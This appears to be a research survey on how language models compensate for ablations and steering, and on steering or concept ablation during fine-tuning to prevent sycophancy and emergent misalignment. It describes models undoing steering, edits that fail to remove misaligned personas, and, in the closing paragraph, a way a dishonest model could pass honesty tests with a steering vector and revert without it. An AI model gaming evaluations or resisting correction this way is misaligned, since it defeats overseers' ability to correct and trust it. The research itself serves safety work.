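Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair followed the ablation of many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from word to word, even for the same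 head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the right word scored higher after the ablation than before.

One cause of repair needs no response from any other component. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. In the simplest case, where no later component reads the head's output, the score $z$ changes by

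$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta z_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta z_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The same formula applies to the lead of one word over another. Suppose the right word leads a wrong one by 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that lead, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The lead then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rescaling has restored 0.19, or 38% of what the head contributed.

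Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers, rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they looked only at the words where each head mattered most and capped extreme values. Rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head, on the words where it mattered most, setting its output to zero always lowered the rescaling factor, while inserting its output from other text lowered the factor on 91% of those words.

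The other cause is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier component writes. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the two together add 0.3. Ablating the head leaves the neuron with nothing to cancel, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differ from text to text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the words.

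### Why larger models may repair less

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted, and that this explanation resembles anti-erasure. In their dose experiments on true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 directions downstream of the neurons that carry the model's verdict. Of these, 68 responded in proportion to the dose, and 52 of the 68 opposed the verdict signal. These counterweights were already active in the unedited model, so ablating the main neurons only released them. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. The researchers selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the counts don't show how common counterweights are in general.

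An editor can plan for a counteracting effect that is always present more easily than for a backup that switches on only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues could roughly rank how strongly the directions would respond from the weights alone, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Ablating components one at a time is a poorer guide. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small that way, the ranking barely distinguished the known backups from other heads, scoring 0.60 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 when they ranked the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed. An editor who wants to remove a behavior should therefore search again after each removal. The same applies to the redundant cheese circuits in the maze-solving mouse.

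Larger models have more components that could act as backups, so one might expect them to repair more. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, and divided up the result exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the contribution to the right name's lead that the edit removed, and $H$ is the loss that remains in the output. $R$ is the drop in suppression from heads that normally suppress the name, $B$ is the net change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.

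When the removed contribution was 0.5, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55, so its lead ended slightly larger than before the edit. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. Much of the difference comes from the heads that suppress the lead. They normally subtract about 1.1 from it in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model can recover more when they subtract less. The other components also made up for less in the larger models. An ablation that looks harmless in a small model can therefore do real damage in a large one. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second family of models, but on the same task, which depends on a few identifiable heads. Models may compensate differently for edits to a goal or habit that involves more of the network.

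### Recovery within one response

In steering experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, the largest of five models recovered most often. The researchers gave the models 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or organize a closet. While a model answered, they boosted one sparse autoencoder feature at every token. They chose features unrelated to the question and excluded the 100 most active in the model's normal answer.

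The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92. Another language model did the scoring and divided each answer into attempts, counting a new attempt only where the answer explicitly started over.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, while no model started over without steering. In about half of those answers, the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the model's rate of successful recovery was 3.8%, compared with under 1% for the smaller models. A recovery can count as successful even if the last attempt is still partly off topic. In the answer about probability that began with body positions, the second attempt scored 75 but still mentioned Snell's law, a rule from optics.

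A model may restart its answer because it detects the steering vector in its activations, or only because it has already written off-topic text. To test whether the text alone was enough, the researchers gave the unsteered model the off-topic openings of steered answers as the beginning of its own answer. It started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model started over in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to help.

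McKenzie and colleagues also examined what keeps the answer on topic after the model corrects itself, while the steering vector is still active. For 447 successful recoveries, they compared the corrected text with two kinds of new steered text. Steered answers written from scratch scored 8.7 for relevance. Steered text that continued a clean, on-topic opening of matching length scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. They suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that take effect once the model corrects itself. Selection probably contributes too, because they picked these 447 answers for having improved, whereas the new text could turn out well or badly.

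Some evidence suggests that recovery has an internal mechanism. Setting 26 features to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not lower it. In a repeat with 20 new questions, zeroing all 26 features reduced recoveries from about 12 in 239 answers to about 9 in 238, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

With a 3.8% recovery rate, steering usually held, but recoveries could matter over a long task. If each of 50 answers had an independent 3.8% chance of recovery, the chance of at least one would be about 86%. McKenzie and colleagues also tried to measure unannounced recoveries with another judge, but the judge was unreliable. A person gave an average score of 3.3 to answers that the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery.

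The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of model size. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through the network and the other models 48% to 62% of the way through, so the largest model had more computation left to recover. They chose that layer partly because recoveries were easier to interpret there. They also excluded abstract features, because models struggle to recognize that kind of steering as abnormal. The 3.8% rate may therefore not apply to a vector for refusal or honesty, which would change how a model answers without taking it off topic.

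### When only the fluency comes back

After an edit, a model may recover its original goal or only its ability to write coherently. Suppose a model is asked about probability and steered toward body positions. If its answer changes from gibberish to a coherent essay on body positions, the edit still holds. If the answer returns to probability, the model has bypassed the edit. A test that measures only coherence would count both as recoveries, so researchers need separate scores for coherence, the original behavior and the intended new behavior.

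Training can also teach a model to write corrections that don't help. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that go off topic and then correct themselves. With more of these examples, the steered model restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. A prompt worked better in the larger model. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%.

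Within a forward pass, backup heads restore a particular answer, such as the right name, while rescaling only strengthens whatever answer the remaining components favor. If an ablation has already put a new answer ahead, rescaling increases that answer's lead.

### Steering toward a trait to keep it out of the weights

Models can adapt to an edit during training, as when SOLAR-10.7B returned to giving long answers and when agents trained with an action mask came to depend on the mask. Some researchers use this adaptation deliberately by applying an edit during fine-tuning, letting the weights adapt, and then removing the edit.

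A simple calculation shows why the direction of the edit matters. Suppose a language model fits its training data best when a trait, such as sycophancy, is at a level of 1. The weights supply an amount $w$, which starts at 0, and a steering vector supplies $s$. If training minimizes $(w + s - 1)^2$, it ends with $w = 1 - s$, which is the level of the trait that remains after researchers remove the vector. That level is below 1 if the vector added the trait during training and above 1 if it subtracted it.

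| Edit during training | Trait left in the weights |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Steering toward the trait, $s = 0.8$ | 0.2 |
| Steering away from it, $s = -0.8$ | 1.8 |
| Removing the trait's direction | 0 |

In the last row, the trait is absent from the activations regardless of the weights. Changing $w$ doesn't affect the error, so training on that error doesn't change $w$.

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), means steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested it on three models fine-tuned on sycophantic answers or on answers with made-up facts. Without steering, this training raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the strongest setting, and how often the model complied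 with harmful requests from HarmBench before and after steering to prevent hallucination.

| Model | Sycophancy left (%) | Hallucination left (%) | Harmful compliance, no steering (%) | Harmful compliance, steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The method reduced the traits only partly, perhaps because one vector captures only part of what the models learn from the data. Scores on a general-knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths, and answers stayed coherent. The largest effect was on refusal, which neither of those measures would have revealed. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering largely counteracted this.

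The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and less favorable. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while on another the score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller shifts could be due to chance.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, a kind of narrow training that can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Without steering, 24.2% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Steering away from the misalignment direction during training raised the rate to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Steering with random directions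 left the rate at or below the level without steering. As in the simple model, the weights had apparently learned extra misalignment to offset the steering. A developer who subtracts a bad trait during training, hoping to teach the model to avoid it, may end up strengthening it.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions from the residual stream throughout training and leaves the finished model unedited. Drake and Eberstadt report that when models were trained on insecure code, the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

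*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares several places and times for such an edit. Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted a few directions from Qwen2.5-14B that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. The table shows how removing them affected the share of misaligned answers.

| What Nadaf removed | Without the edit (%) | With the edit (%) |
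|---|---|---|
| Persona directions, from activations during training | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Random directions, from activations during training | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| Persona directions, from weight updates during training | 26.7 | 26.6 |

Removing the persona directions from the activations only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the timing of the edit matters. This may be because the model has other ways to produce the behavior once it has learned it, or because the later edit is weaker.

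Filtering the weight updates may have failed because a component's output depends on its input as well as its weights. If a component's output is $h = Wz$, its output along a persona direction $d$ is $(d^\top W)z$. The filter keeps $d^\top W$ fixed, but training can still increase the output along $d$ by changing $z$ through earlier layers. Filtering the activations prevents this.

The successful edit had a serious side effect: it stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, and the model's score for following that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. Reckless advice may be one expression of the persona that Nadaf removed. A model trained on harmless data with the same edit learned its task fully, but because of the scoring method, this is weak evidence that the edit spares other skills.

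Editing the weights after training did not make misaligned behavior harder to bring back. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weights that write to the residual stream, then injected the persona again. Misaligned behavior returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what they captured lay in the space that the edit was meant to clear.

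A method that blocked all learning would also prevent misalignment, so a fair comparison needs training data that also teach something useful. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used nine such setups. In one, the data contained dangerous sports advice written in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. When a method suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly, the model often learned less of the wanted one. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering, though the uncertainty was large.

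They also tested a method from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), in which a system prompt brings out the unwanted trait during training and is removed afterward. The prompt corresponds to $s$ in the simple model. But the trait can remain in the weights and reappear under a similar prompt. Riché and colleagues found that misalignment returned even when they told the model in a new prompt that it was not malicious.

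The researchers' alternative replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter during fine-tuning, keep its weights fixed, and then remove it. The basic version created no such triggers in three setups where prompting did, but a variant that retained more of the wanted trait created some.

### Resistance to attackers and developers

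These forms of compensation don't depend on who made the edit or why. Whether an attacker steers a model away from refusing dangerous requests or a developer steers it away from sycophancy, later layers may restore part of the old behavior, or the model may write a correction and return to the old behavior. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a helpful steering vector from a hostile one, so the resistance that protects good behavior from tampering also makes bad behavior harder to correct. Vision-R1's rejection of inserted facts similarly blocks both false claims and legitimate updates.

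A developer who controls the whole model can leave out prompts that encourage recovery, or ablate features that contribute to it, before making a correction. An attacker who has stolen the weights can do the same, but one who can only inject a vector can't. Resistance to edits is therefore a better defense against limited tampering than against someone with full control. It can still interfere with the developer's corrections when nobody knows which components are compensating.

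Edits during fine-tuning can be misused in a similar way. Preventative steering reduces how much fine-tuning shifts the weights toward a trait, and the same arithmetic applies to good traits. If someone supplied honesty with a steering vector while training a dishonest model on honest answers, the training would change the weights less. The model could pass its tests with the vector in place and return to dishonest answers without it.
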